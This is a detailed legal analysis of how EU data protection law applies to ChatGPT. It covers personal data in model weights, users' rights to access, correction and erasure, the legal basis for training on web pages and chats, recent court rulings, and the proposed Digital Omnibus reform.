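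A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in its training data, the likelihood of someone obtaining that person's data from the model is insignificant. This applies both to extracting the data directly and to obtaining it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

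Evidence that a model is anonymous has to come mainly from its developer. Regulators can examine how the developer chose and filtered its sources, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks. According to the EDPB, a successful test proves resistance only to the attacks tested. A public model may need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use. If the developer's documents do not support its claim of anonymity, the regulator can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

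### Which premises the evidence supports

The EDPB agrees with Hamburg that models do not usually contain records that anyone could isolate, but it argues that they can still contain personal data, because information can relate to a person even in an encoded form. The EDPB's position is more convincing. The individual characters in a text file carry no information about anyone either, but a file with Mia Müller's address in it still contains personal data.

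Hamburg's premise about correlations is right for most of what a model learns, but not where the model has learned something true of only one person. If a model given a woman's name and town assigns a high probability to each digit of her phone number in turn, the correlation is about her. The extraction experiments on GPT-2 found such cases.

The commissioner also argues that weights differ from encrypted text because no key could restore all the training data. But a single recoverable phone number is enough to affect its owner. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes the middle position that a model contains only the few personal data it has memorised, and that the prompt is the key to them. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argue that all such models memorise some of their training data, so the GDPR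 can still apply after training.

Both sides apply the same legal test to extraction but disagree about the facts. The commissioner describes reproducing training text as something fine-tuned models do, usually under attack. But GPT-2 and GPT-Neo reproduced training text without fine-tuning. An attacker also doesn't always need the training data, since someone who obtains a phone number can call it. Most importantly, the test includes the developer's own means, and OpenAI already has the training data.

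Hamburg's position also has some support, since experiments by Luo and colleagues suggest that the risk to a randomly chosen person is small. But the EDPB's standard must be met for every person in the training data. A model that reliably reveals one private individual's number fails it, and it is hard to see how a large model trained on the open web could be shown to pass.

Regulators are supposed to take "utmost account" of the EDPB's opinion, but it does not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can settle for the whole EU whether a model contains personal data. The German federal commissioner (BfDI) held a public consultation on the subject in 2025, according to its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*.

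### Chats and images passed on without names

Companies also claim that data are anonymous when they remove names before passing them to someone else. The Court of Justice considered such a case in September 2025.

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. The comments were pseudonymised, meaning that each had a random code instead of a name and only the SRB could match the codes to people. Some commenters complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments with Deloitte.

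In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed the authors' opinions. Whether the authors were identifiable depended on who held the comments. The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in another way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information.

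The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty depends on what the organisation collecting the data can do at the time of collection. The Court explained that people need this information to decide whether to hand over their data. It sent the case back to the lower court to decide the remaining issues.

The case concerned a separate regulation for EU bodies, but the ruling applies equally to the GDPR because the two laws define personal data in essentially the same way (Data Protection Report, *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law*, 2025).

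OpenAI therefore has to tell users about the contractors who rate their chats. Removing usernames does not by itself make the chats anonymous for those contractors. Deloitte received answers to a short form about a bank's valuation, sorted by theme, whereas OpenAI's contractors may see a whole conversation. If its details identify the user, the conversation is personal data for the contractors too.

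OpenAI says it cannot link the images its agents posted online to accounts, but that would not help the company if others could identify the people in them. The Court recalled an earlier ruling that impersonal data can become personal when an organisation makes them available to others who have reasonable means of identifying the person. They are then personal data for those others and, indirectly, for the organisation itself. A photograph with a recognisable face, on a page that anyone with the link can open, would probably meet this condition, though a picture of a landscape usually would not.

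The ruling also affects the dispute about models. If identifiability depends on who holds the data, the same weights might be personal data for OpenAI, which can check a reply against its training text, but not for a small firm that runs a copy and has no realistic way to extract anything. This supports Hamburg's conclusion for some users of models, but not for their developers. The law could change, because the European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would alter the definition of personal data.

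### What a request to OpenAI can reach

The GDPR gives people the right to see their data (Article 15), have errors corrected (Article 16), have data erased in certain circumstances (Article 17) and object to some uses (Article 21). Even the Hamburg commissioner accepts that the first three rights apply to a chatbot's input and output. How much a request achieves depends on where the data are.

| Where the data are | Can OpenAI find one person's data? | Can it correct or remove them? |
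|---|---|---|
| Account and saved chats | Yes, for account holders | Yes, with the exceptions in its deletion rules |
| Training text | Only by searching for specific details, such as an email address | It can filter those details out of future training |
| Model weights | Only indirectly, by questioning the model | Not with certainty, short of retraining |
| Replies | Only once the model has written them | It can block some replies |

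### Access

The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes an access request that someone sent to OpenAI in June 2023. They asked for a copy of all the personal data about them that the company had used to train any model, and the names of everyone with whom it had shared their data. Dissatisfied with the answer, they complained to the Dutch regulator that October. The complaint reached Ireland in April 2024, and OpenAI provided a copy of the data it held in October 2024, 16 months after the request.

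The complainant replied that the data were still not easily accessible. OpenAI explained that its training text has no index of people, so it cannot look someone up as a search engine would. It can search for a specific verified detail, such as an email address, but this would miss other passages about the same person. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing.

This search shows very little, because a dataset can contain someone's name in a hundred news articles without containing their email address. A search for the name would find more, but it would also return passages about other people with the same name, and giving those to the complainant could breach the other people's privacy. OpenAI could narrow the search if the complainant supplied an employer, a town or the web addresses of pages that mention them. The record does not mention any such search.

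The DPC closed the complaint in May 2025 because the person had not written back to say they were dissatisfied. It did not rule on whether one search for an email address satisfies the right of access.

The access right has even less practical effect on the weights. OpenAI could ask its model about the person many times, with web search turned off, and hand over the replies, but these would mix memorised facts with guesses and would miss any fact the questions did not bring out.

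### Correction

The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb has brought two complaints about false statements by ChatGPT. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block data on certain prompts. According to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), blocking leaves the false information in the system.

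The second, much more serious complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, who asked ChatGPT who he was. The reply, quoted in noyb (2025), falsely described him as a father sentenced to 21 years for murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and trying to murder the third. It correctly gave his home town and number of sons, and the age gap was close to the real one. Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received a standard answer. noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model to give accurate results about him.

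Jansen and Per Meyerdierks argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether an invented murder is data about Holmen depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. If Holmen had asked for a crime story with himself as the villain, no reader would take the result as information about him. But he asked a factual question and got a factual-sounding answer with his name and true details. That answer is information relating to an identifiable person even though the murder was invented, and the EDPB accepts that personal data can be inaccurate.

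Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and requires controllers to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. OpenAI claims that it cannot correct the model, and whether it has taken every reasonable step depends partly on whether that claim is true.

The claim is largely right about the weights. The Hamburg commissioner also says that nobody can adjust individual weights without risking the model's overall performance, and nobody can yet prove that unlearning methods have removed information. The weights may not even contain the error. If OpenAI asked the model for the public figure's birth date 20 times with web search turned off and got the same wrong date 18 times, the model would probably have learned that date from somewhere. If OpenAI got 15 different dates, the model would be guessing. It seems to have guessed in Holmen's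 case, since noyb describes the story as completely made up and there was probably no article about the murders for the model to learn from.

OpenAI could correct most of ChatGPT's replies about a person's birth date without changing the model's weights. Its software assembles the context window before every reply, and could add the verified date whenever someone asks about that person. The company would have to check the identity of people who ask for corrections and tell them apart from others with the same name, but Google already does similar work when Europeans ask it to remove search results for their names. A list of corrections for people who come forward therefore looks like a reasonable step, even if OpenAI cannot correct the model itself.

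Blocking could nearly satisfy the duty of accuracy in Holmen's case, because he does not need ChatGPT to say anything about him, and a reply that does not mention him cannot make a false claim about him. But the block would have to work however someone phrased the question. A filter that catches "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" might miss a request for a list of Norwegian murder cases. Even if OpenAI tested the block with 300 different questions and found no failures, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 100 such questions get past it.

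Blocking is not enough for the public figure, because Article 16 gives a right to have inaccurate data corrected, and ChatGPT does not correct a birth date by refusing to give one. A filter broad enough to catch every question about the date might also suppress accurate information about the person or about others with the same name.

On Hamburg's view that the model stores no personal data, the duty of accuracy does not apply to it, so a block that works on every reply would be enough for someone who only wants the falsehood to stop. If the EDPB is right and the wrong date is personal data that can be recovered from the weights, OpenAI also holds an inaccurate date, which blocking does not remove.

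Disclaimers are a weaker answer. OpenAI warns users that "Output may not always be accurate". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* quotes Joakim Söderberg, a lawyer at noyb, as saying that showing users "a tiny disclaimer" is clearly not enough. He is right about errors that someone has already reported. A credit agency could not leave a false unpaid debt on a customer's file and rely on a note that some entries may be wrong. The warning helps readers judge replies in general and is part of being open about how ChatGPT works. But it doesn't identify which reply is false, and the GDPR requires the controller to act on the particular error.

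When ChatGPT has no reliable information about a person, it could say so, which would tell the reader more than a general warning. Web search can also help. OpenAI added it after Holmen asked his question, and noyb accepts that the new version may be less likely to repeat the story.

Neither complaint has led to a decision on these questions. noyb's log of the birth-date case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the Austrian regulator first tried to arrange a settlement. OpenAI answered the public figure's access request in June 2024, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September the Austrian regulator decided that the case was not its responsibility alone, and by January 2025 the complaint had reached a complaint-handling unit at the DPC. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the case as pending in autumn 2026. The Norwegian regulator also passed Holmen's complaint to the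 DPC, and noyb still listed it as pending 20 months after filing it.

### Erasure and objection

People can ask OpenAI to erase their data if, for example, they have withdrawn consent, have successfully objected to the processing, or can show that it was unlawful. Article 17 makes exceptions for purposes such as freedom of expression and legal claims, but has no general exception for cost. The dispute between Hamburg and the EDPB matters most for this right, because nobody can demand erasure from the weights on Hamburg's view, while the EDPB's view allows it for people whose data can be recovered from them.

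If the EDPB is right, OpenAI can comply either by removing the data from the weights, through retraining or unlearning, or by making the data so hard to recover that they no longer count as personal. Blocking replies helps with the second option because it makes the data harder to extract by asking questions. However, the EDPB warns that such measures may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model, which OpenAI's own staff have.

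When a company publishes its model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's filters. The company also cannot recall the copies, so noyb doubts that Meta could update or withdraw its published Llama models to satisfy such requests.

When Italy's Garante lifted its temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, it required OpenAI to set up ways for people to exercise their rights to correction and erasure, according to Chiara (2025). A request form does not show that data have been removed from the model, so a regulator assessing such a tool would have to query the model before and after a request is processed.

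The right to object applies whenever a controller relies on legitimate interest, as OpenAI does for training. After an objection, the controller must stop processing the person's data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. In the Dutch case, OpenAI promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training and not to train on content from their account.

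This promise leaves out much of the information about a person. If the woman in Lyon objected and gave OpenAI her email address and phone number, the filter could remove both wherever they appeared. It would not recognise a local news story that described her as the pharmacist who had won a tax dispute with the city. If she found the story, she could add its web address to her objection.

Objecting also does not change models that OpenAI has already trained. Meta says that objections to its AI training count only if people make them before training starts, which noyb considers an unlawful limit on the right. OpenAI's promise to the Dutch complainant set no deadline for objections, but it too covered only future training. People who have never used ChatGPT are at a particular disadvantage because they have no account settings to change and may not know that OpenAI has collected pages about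 them until a model has been trained on those pages.

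## The legal basis for training on web pages and chats

OpenAI can rely on a legitimate interest in training only if the interests of the people whose data it uses do not outweigh its own. If they do, the training was unlawful from the start, and honouring objections afterwards does not make it lawful.

### Why companies do not ask for consent

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and expressed by a clear action, so silence does not count. A company that copies billions of web pages could not get consent from everyone those pages mention. A news story about a pharmacist in Lyon who won a tax dispute, for example, may also name her lawyer and a city official. To ask for their consent, the company would have to identify all three and find their addresses, which means collecting more personal data than the story contains. If one of them did not answer, it would have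 to leave the page out.

People can withdraw consent at any time and can then usually demand that their data be erased, but a company cannot reliably remove that data from a model it has already trained.

Most of the other legal bases fit no better. OpenAI has no contract with most of the people named on the web, and it can answer a user's question without training on it. No law requires a company to train a chatbot, and training does not protect anyone's life or serve as a public task. That leaves legitimate interest, and the EDPB points out in Opinion 28/2024 that the GDPR does not rank the legal bases.

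It would be practical for OpenAI to ask for consent to train on chats, because account holders log in and the company already asks Europeans to agree to personalised ads. It nevertheless relies on legitimate interest for chats too, and using them by default brings in far more data than asking for consent would.

### The test on public web pages

OpenAI has to carry out a three-step test before training starts and keep a written record of it. Italy's Garante found in 2024 that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying a legal basis, and the company challenged the finding in court.

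First, the interest must be lawful, precisely described and real. The EDPB lists developing a chat assistant as an example of such an interest, so OpenAI easily meets this requirement. A company that gathered text in case it proved useful one day would not, because its interest would be speculative.

The training must also be necessary for that interest, meaning that no less intrusive method would work just as well. Building a general chatbot without any personal data seems very hard, because names appear throughout news, history and ordinary conversation. But that only justifies using text in which people appear. Training a model to use language does not require strangers' phone numbers, so a developer that could easily mask them and did not would have trouble showing that using them was necessary. OpenAI says it masks such details and leaves out sites that mainly collect them.

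In the last step, the company weighs its interest against the interests of the people in the data. Regulators look at how sensitive the data are, how the company collected them and what could happen as a result. The EDPB considers scraping risky because it indiscriminately collects large amounts of data about many people, and warns that people who feel watched may censor themselves. Benefits also count, since some of the people in the training text use the chatbot.

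If people's interests and rights outweigh the company's interests, it can add safeguards. For scraping, the EDPB suggests leaving out publications that could expose someone to abuse and obeying robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should not copy from a website. Developers can also replace names and email addresses with invented ones. Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as additional safeguards.

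With these precautions, the case for training on a politician's speech or a company's press release is strong. It is much weaker for the story about the pharmacist, who didn't write it and may not want it to spread. A developer that assesses its whole collection at once can overlook pages like this one among the harmless ones.

### The test on users' chats

OpenAI's interest in chats is the same, but necessity is harder to show because the company knows its users and can ask their permission. In October 2024 the Court of Justice pointed out that a Dutch tennis federation could have asked its members before selling their details to sponsors. The EDPB refers regulators to that passage of the judgment when a company has a direct relationship with the people whose data it uses.

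OpenAI could answer that asking users for consent would not work as well. If one in twenty of a billion users agreed, the company would still have the chats of 50 million people, but those people might differ from the rest, for example by including few speakers of smaller languages. OpenAI could test this by training one model on chats from people who had agreed and another on chats from everyone, then comparing the two. It already trains its models without business customers' chats unless they opt in.

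The balance of interests is also less favourable to OpenAI than it looks, because a chat is usually far more private than a web page. In a 2023 ruling against Meta, the Court accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest but found it "doubtful" that this could override users' interests, especially a child's, given the scale and impact of the processing and the fact that users could not reasonably expect it. Meta had been combining people's activity on other websites and apps with their Facebook accounts, which is more intrusive than a company training on chats with its own assistant. OpenAI also has an advantage over a web scraper because it can tell its users what it does and let them refuse.

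Of the two uses, training on chats has the weaker legal case, mainly because OpenAI could ask first.

### What people can reasonably expect

The GDPR's introductory text says that people's interests may override the company's if they do not reasonably expect the processing. According to the EDPB, neither meeting the duty to inform people nor including a passage in a privacy policy is enough to establish that expectation. For web data, relevant factors include whether the person published the information, on what kind of site, and whether they know it is online.

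*The Digital Omnibus and AI*, published on ztfr.eu, argues that people generally do not expect developers to train models on their data, which weighs against the developer. That was true of nearly anyone who posted in a forum in 2012, but it is less obviously true now that AI training is constantly in the news. Under the GDPR, the relevant expectations are those people could have when the company collected the data, not when they wrote them. A developer that scrapes the 2012 post today can therefore argue that its author has had years to delete it. This argument assumes that the author remembers the post, and it doesn't apply to the pharmacist, who cannot delete a newspaper's article.

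The EDPB distinguishes between using chats to adapt a service to one user and using them to change it for all customers. If the woman in Lyon tells ChatGPT she is anaemic, she expects it to remember this when she next asks about food. She is much less likely to expect the chat to help train a model that strangers use.

### Opting out

Under Article 21, people who object must give reasons relating to their own situation. The EDPB suggests going further by letting people opt out before training begins, without giving a reason. It also suggests leaving time between collecting data and training on them, so that people can object.

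ChatGPT users can turn off training on their chats without giving a reason, which strengthens OpenAI's legal position on training on chats. But the setting protects only the person who uses it. If a woman asks how to care for her mother, who has dementia, the chat includes information about the mother's illness, and the mother has no setting to turn off.

Opting out helps chat users much more than people whose data was collected from web pages, who may learn of the training too late to prevent it. An opt-out that few people can use in time should carry little weight in the balancing test.

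### Special category data

A company that passes the three-step test still needs an exception under Article 9 to train on special category data, and legitimate interest is not one. The two most relevant exceptions are explicit consent and data that the person has manifestly made public. The second covers a candidate's announcement of her party membership, but not a newspaper report about someone's illness. The woman who uploaded her blood test has neither published it nor explicitly agreed to let OpenAI train on it. Removing her name avoids the problem only if nobody could identify her from the remaining data.

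The Court's 2023 ruling on Meta makes the rule even stricter. When a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, Article 9 prohibits processing any of the data if even one sensitive item is not covered by an exception. Any large collection of web pages contains such an item, so the ruling, read literally, would make it unlawful to train a general language model on the European web.

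Regulators have not gone that far. The Irish regulator, for instance, had LinkedIn filter out sensitive material but did not forbid the training. However, filters miss some of this material, and no exception in the current text covers what they miss.

### The Cologne judgment on Meta

A German court considered these arguments in May 2025. Meta had announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused on 23 May.

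The judges found that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no less intrusive method would work as well, since a developer cannot reliably anonymise so much text. In the balancing step, they gave weight to Meta's precautions. Meta used only public posts that search engines could find, removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, informed its users, and let them object or make their posts private. The court accepted that the posts would include information about children and other third parties, some of it sensitive, but still found in Meta's favour.

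The court's boldest reasoning concerned special category data. The judges held that if a post reveals sensitive information about someone other than its author, the prohibition applies only once that person asks for the information to be removed. They borrowed this from the Court of Justice's approach to search engines, which must act on sensitive results when someone complains. The comparison is weak because Meta chooses its training data and cannot remove a sentence from a finished model, whereas a search engine can remove a link the same day.

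The judgment is good evidence that a court may accept legitimate interest for public posts when people have had notice and a way to object. It is weaker evidence about the web pages OpenAI trains on, because most of the people they mention have no account with OpenAI and never got a notice. It is almost no evidence about private chats. The judges also had only a few weeks and made a provisional assessment, as courts do in urgent cases.

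Later proceedings did not test the reasoning much further. Hamburg's data protection commissioner dropped its urgent procedure against Meta within days of the judgment. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected an application by the Dutch foundation SOMI because the matter was not urgent enough, without deciding whether the training was lawful.

### If a developer trained its model unlawfully

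A regulator that finds the training unlawful can fine the developer or order it to delete part of the dataset. If that is not possible, it can order the deletion of the whole dataset or even the model. The order must be proportionate, so a regulator would consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead. The EDPB's opinion covers three scenarios for the model's later use.

In one case, the developer uses a model that still contains personal data. The regulator has to judge from the circumstances whether the unlawful training also makes this use unlawful. If the developer relies on legitimate interest for the use as well, the earlier violation counts against it in the balancing step.

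When a company uses another developer's model that still contains personal data, it has to check whether the developer trained the model lawfully, in more detail when the risk is higher. It should ask where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. The Hamburg commissioner is more lenient and holds only the developer responsible for unlawful training.

In the last scenario, the developer trains the model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the earlier violation does not affect its use. Regulators can still punish the unlawful training, and the developer would have to show that the model passes the strict test of anonymity. National law can add consequences. The EDPB cites an Italian provision under which nobody may use data processed in breach of data protection rules.

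### Private messages reached through agents

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has taken its firmest public position on training data in a case that combines these problems. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, concerns several companies that had planned to train models on private messages from email or messaging accounts that users had linked to an agent or a similar tool. After discussions with the DPC, the companies committed not to do this.

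The DPC called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said it does not comply with the GDPR. The intrusion on non-users is serious because someone who emails a friend does not expect an AI company to train on the message, probably doesn't know that the friend uses an agent, and has no setting to turn off. The friend's agreement to link a mailbox does not cover the sender. Training on public text would also serve much the same interest with less intrusion, so the plan is hard to justify under the necessity test as well as the balancing test.

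Some of the companies also promised not to train on special category data, and the DPC is still discussing this and other issues with them. The DPC describes them only as global technology companies for which it is the lead authority. OpenAI has its European base in Dublin and offers such an agent, but the statement does not show whether it was one of the companies.

The commitments are valuable, but they are not a formal decision that a court has reviewed, and the DPC says it may take further action if needed. The DPC's statement also does not address users who copy a friend's message into ChatGPT by hand with the training switch on, which puts the friend in the same position as someone whose message an agent fetched.

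### The proposed reform

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also amend rules on cookies, data sharing and security reporting. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the package's promoters expect it to save €5 billion by 2029. Separate changes to the deadlines in the EU's AI Act have been in force since July 2026.

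The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote, resisted at first. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* describes an early compromise that deleted the new definition of personal data. In April 2026 the governments also opposed the clause on AI training, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By October they had accepted an altered version. Their ambassadors agreed the Council's position, document 14756/26, on 21 October, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

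| | GDPR now | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | No specific rule; companies rely on legitimate interest | A new Article 88c names legitimate interest and adds an unconditional right to object | Article 88bis names legitimate interest and refers to the ordinary right to object |
| Special category data | Prohibited unless an exception applies | New exception for data left in training sets despite precautions | Similar exception, for incidental traces only |
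| Definition of personal data | Information relating to an identifiable person | Not personal for a holder who cannot identify the person | Unchanged, but a new Article 25a covers pseudonymised data |
| Reporting breaches to the regulator | Within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Within 96 hours, if a high risk is likely, through one EU portal | Same deadline and threshold, through national portals |

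The clause would allow companies to rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that the balancing step would remain, because it is part of legitimate interest. The change would therefore mostly settle whether training can qualify at all. It would leave open whether OpenAI needs to use chats without asking, as well as the question of private messages, although companies would surely cite the new article in their favour.

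**Special category data.** This change matters more, because present law does not deal with the problem well. The exception covers sensitive data only if they are an incidental leftover that the company did not set out to collect. If the company finds such data, it must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. The exception suits stray medical details on web pages better than it suits chats. Nearly half the people in Tran and colleagues' survey had discussed health with a chatbot, so OpenAI could hardly call health data in its chats incidental unless it had tried to filter them out.

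**Pseudonymised data.** White & Case (2026), a law firm, expected the Commission's definition to give some businesses stronger arguments that the GDPR does not apply to them. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in February 2026. The Supervisor said the definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council left the definition unchanged but included part of the idea in its Article 25a, under which pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party who cannot identify the people concerned. The data become personal again if that party passes them to someone who can. This largely follows the Court's ruling on the bank creditors' comments. Anyone who processes data on another organisation's behalf would stay under the GDPR even if they could not identify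 anyone. This would probably include the contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI.

The longer deadline for reporting breaches is a minor change. Hickman of White & Case thought it would "make very little difference for most companies", since first reports are always sketchy. The higher threshold could matter more. Companies already have to tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high. Regulators currently hear of some breaches that the victims do not, and can order the company to inform them. Under the Council's text, a company that judged the risk to be moderate would tell neither the regulator nor the victims, and nobody outside would check its judgement. It's not clear that OpenAI would have had to report the March 2023 caching fault under that text, though the fault exposed chat titles and partial card details.

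Companies could also refuse unfounded or excessive access requests more easily, according to Cornelißen, though it is unclear by how much.

### The dispute over the reform

The privacy organisation noyb calls the clause on AI training a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. In *AI* (2026), it argues that companies could use almost any personal data they hold, including decades-old posts and data about people who were never their customers, because the law would presume that the companies' interest prevails. noyb also criticises the Commission for using a fast procedure without assessing the effect on fundamental rights. It dismisses the added safeguards as empty because the duties they refer to already apply.

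noyb is right that the safeguards add little. The ordinary right to object is weaker than the unconditional one the Commission had proposed. But its claim that such processing would automatically be lawful goes too far if the balancing step remains. On Cornelißen's reading, the right to object would also apply to AI processing on any legal basis, whereas Article 21 now covers only some of them, so in that respect the text would extend it. How courts would apply the balance is the real uncertainty. A judge could treat Article 88bis as confirming the existing test, or as a signal from lawmakers that AI companies should normally win.

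Supporters include the European AI Forum, whose statement to the Commission, *Digital Omnibus on Data* (2026), complains that the present rules bring legal uncertainty, uneven enforcement between countries and heavy compliance costs, while the United States and China make large-scale training easier. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, said the Council's text would cut costs and boost innovation. According to a note by the Council of the EU, the Commission maintains that it does not intend to weaken protection.

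The complaint about uncertainty is justified for special category data, where the Cologne judges had to stretch the law to avoid banning the training. It does not justify removing people's unconditional right to object, which a company with an opt-out form could respect with very little effort. The two sides also disagree about who would benefit. noyb expects most of the gain to go to American companies that have collected data for decades. That is likely for private data, since few European firms hold anything comparable, but a European start-up that trains on public web pages would also gain some legal certainty.

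Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb lists Germany among the supporters. Both accounts could be right, because the German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen describe concern matters such as trade secrets and cookies, not AI training.

None of this is law. The Council can negotiate only once the European Parliament has a position, and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl reported in October that the Parliament expected to agree in February 2027. That date may slip because divisions within the largest group, the centre-right EPP, have paused the Parliament's negotiations, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a 7 December 2026 report by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The EU's heads of government had asked in March for agreement before the end of the year.

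## What the law requires of organisations that use ChatGPT

An organisation that puts other people's data into ChatGPT has duties of its own, even if the rules on training change. These duties depend first on whether it is in fact a controller, a processor or neither, regardless of the label in its contract. In May 2026 Belgium's data protection authority fined Isabel, which runs a digital identity service, €120,000 in a case about Isabel wrongly classifying itself as a processor, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority issued ruling against Isabel over alleged misqualification*.

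### Four users and their roles

A woman in Lyon who asks ChatGPT about her blood test, or about how to care for her mother, has no duties under the GDPR, because Article 2 exempts what people do in "a purely personal or household activity". The exemption covers only her, so OpenAI, as the controller of the same chat, must still meet all its GDPR obligations to the mother.

The exemption ends when she publishes the information or uses it for work. In 2003 the Court of Justice refused it to a Swedish church volunteer whose web page about her colleagues mentioned that one had injured her foot. Sending a friend a link to the chat about her mother would probably still be exempt, but making the chat searchable on Google would not.

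The owner of a personal ChatGPT account can now become a controller. OpenAI lets users publish websites through ChatGPT Sites, and its *ChatGPT Sites Data Processing Addendum* (2026) contains processor terms for people on Plus, Pro and other individual plans whose site collects personal data. If the woman put up a sign-up page for a patients' group, she would be the controller of the members' details and OpenAI would be her processor. OpenAI would still be the controller of her own blood test data in the same account.

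An employee who pastes a client's letter into a personal ChatGPT account to draft a reply is working, so the exemption for personal activities doesn't apply. The employer remains the controller. Belgium's data protection regulator took this view in January 2026 in a case about private messages shared in a work-related WhatsApp group. Lexgo's *The use of work-related chat groups* reports that the regulator treated employees' use of data as done under the employer's authority and supervision.

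OpenAI is a controller here too, because consumer terms govern the account and OpenAI may train on the letter. The employer has in effect given a client's data to another company for that company's own purposes. It would have to establish a legal basis for this and tell the client, and it can do neither if it doesn't know about the account. If the employee uses the data for private ends, such as looking into a neighbour's finances, the employee can become the controller.

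On a business plan the organisation is the controller and OpenAI the processor, as in the clinic's case, but only as long as OpenAI follows its customer's instructions. A processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and is legally responsible for it. Gibson Dunn (2026), a law firm, describes a French case in which a music streaming platform's supplier kept data on more than 46 million users after the contract had ended and used data to improve its own services without instructions. The regulator, the CNIL, began investigating after the platform reported that users' data had appeared on the darknet.

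A company that builds a chatbot on the API for its own customers is the controller of their conversations, and OpenAI is its processor. If an agency builds the chatbot for a clinic, the clinic is the controller, the agency is the processor and OpenAI is a sub-processor, a processor brought in by another processor. The agency needs the clinic's authorisation to use OpenAI. If the agency also keeps the patients' conversations to improve the chatbot it sells to others, it is a controller for that use.

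### From legal basis to automated decisions

A controller must have a legal basis before it starts processing personal data. The accounting firm that wants to link 200 mailboxes to ChatGPT could rely on legitimate interest for most of its correspondence. Consent from employees would be a weak basis, since few people feel free to refuse their employer, and the firm could hardly collect consent from the 30,000 outsiders who write to those employees.

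The 40,000 messages with special category data also need an Article 9 exception. A clinic can use the exception for medical care under professional secrecy. The accounting firm may have one for payroll, where employment law requires it to handle sick leave, but no exception obviously covers a client who mentions a cancer diagnosis to explain a late tax return. The firm could exclude the mailboxes that receive most of this material, such as the personnel department's, from the link and filter the rest.

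The firm must then tell people how it will use their data. Article 13 of the GDPR covers people who supply their own data, and Article 14 covers people whose data come from elsewhere, such as a colleague whom a client names in an email. The notice must state the purpose, the legal basis, the recipients and any transfer outside the EU. Because the firm is putting existing emails to a new use, it should inform its correspondents before it links the mailboxes. A sentence in every email signature, with a link to the full notice, would reach most current correspondents. Article 14 has an exception for cases where informing people would take disproportionate effort, which would probably cover people mentioned only in passing.

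Article 28 lists what the processor contract must contain. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) has most of the standard terms, though some favour OpenAI. The customer gives general authorisation for sub-processors and has 30 days to object to a new one. If the parties cannot settle the objection within another 30 days, either may end the contract, and OpenAI refunds any prepaid fees. OpenAI may announce a new sub-processor in a blog post, so a customer that wants to be able to object should subscribe to the email notices.

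The customer may audit OpenAI once a year at its own expense, but where the law permits, OpenAI can offer a summary of its own audit reports instead. Few customers will get more than the summary. OpenAI also agrees to return or delete the data at the customer's instruction when the contract ends.

The contract's description of the data states that no sensitive data is "intended to be transferred" unless a user includes it unexpectedly. A clinic that plans to submit blood tests every day would be transferring sensitive data deliberately. Because Article 28 requires the contract to state the type of personal data involved, the clinic should have that line changed before it begins.

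Article 35 gives three examples of processing risky enough to require a DPIA: automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions, large-scale use of special category data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. A shop that uses ChatGPT to reword its advertisements does not need one. The accounting firm almost certainly does, because of those 40,000 messages and because an agent would read them unattended. If the risk is still high after safeguards, the firm must consult its supervisory authority before it starts the processing. OpenAI's contract includes reasonable help with the DPIA and the consultation.

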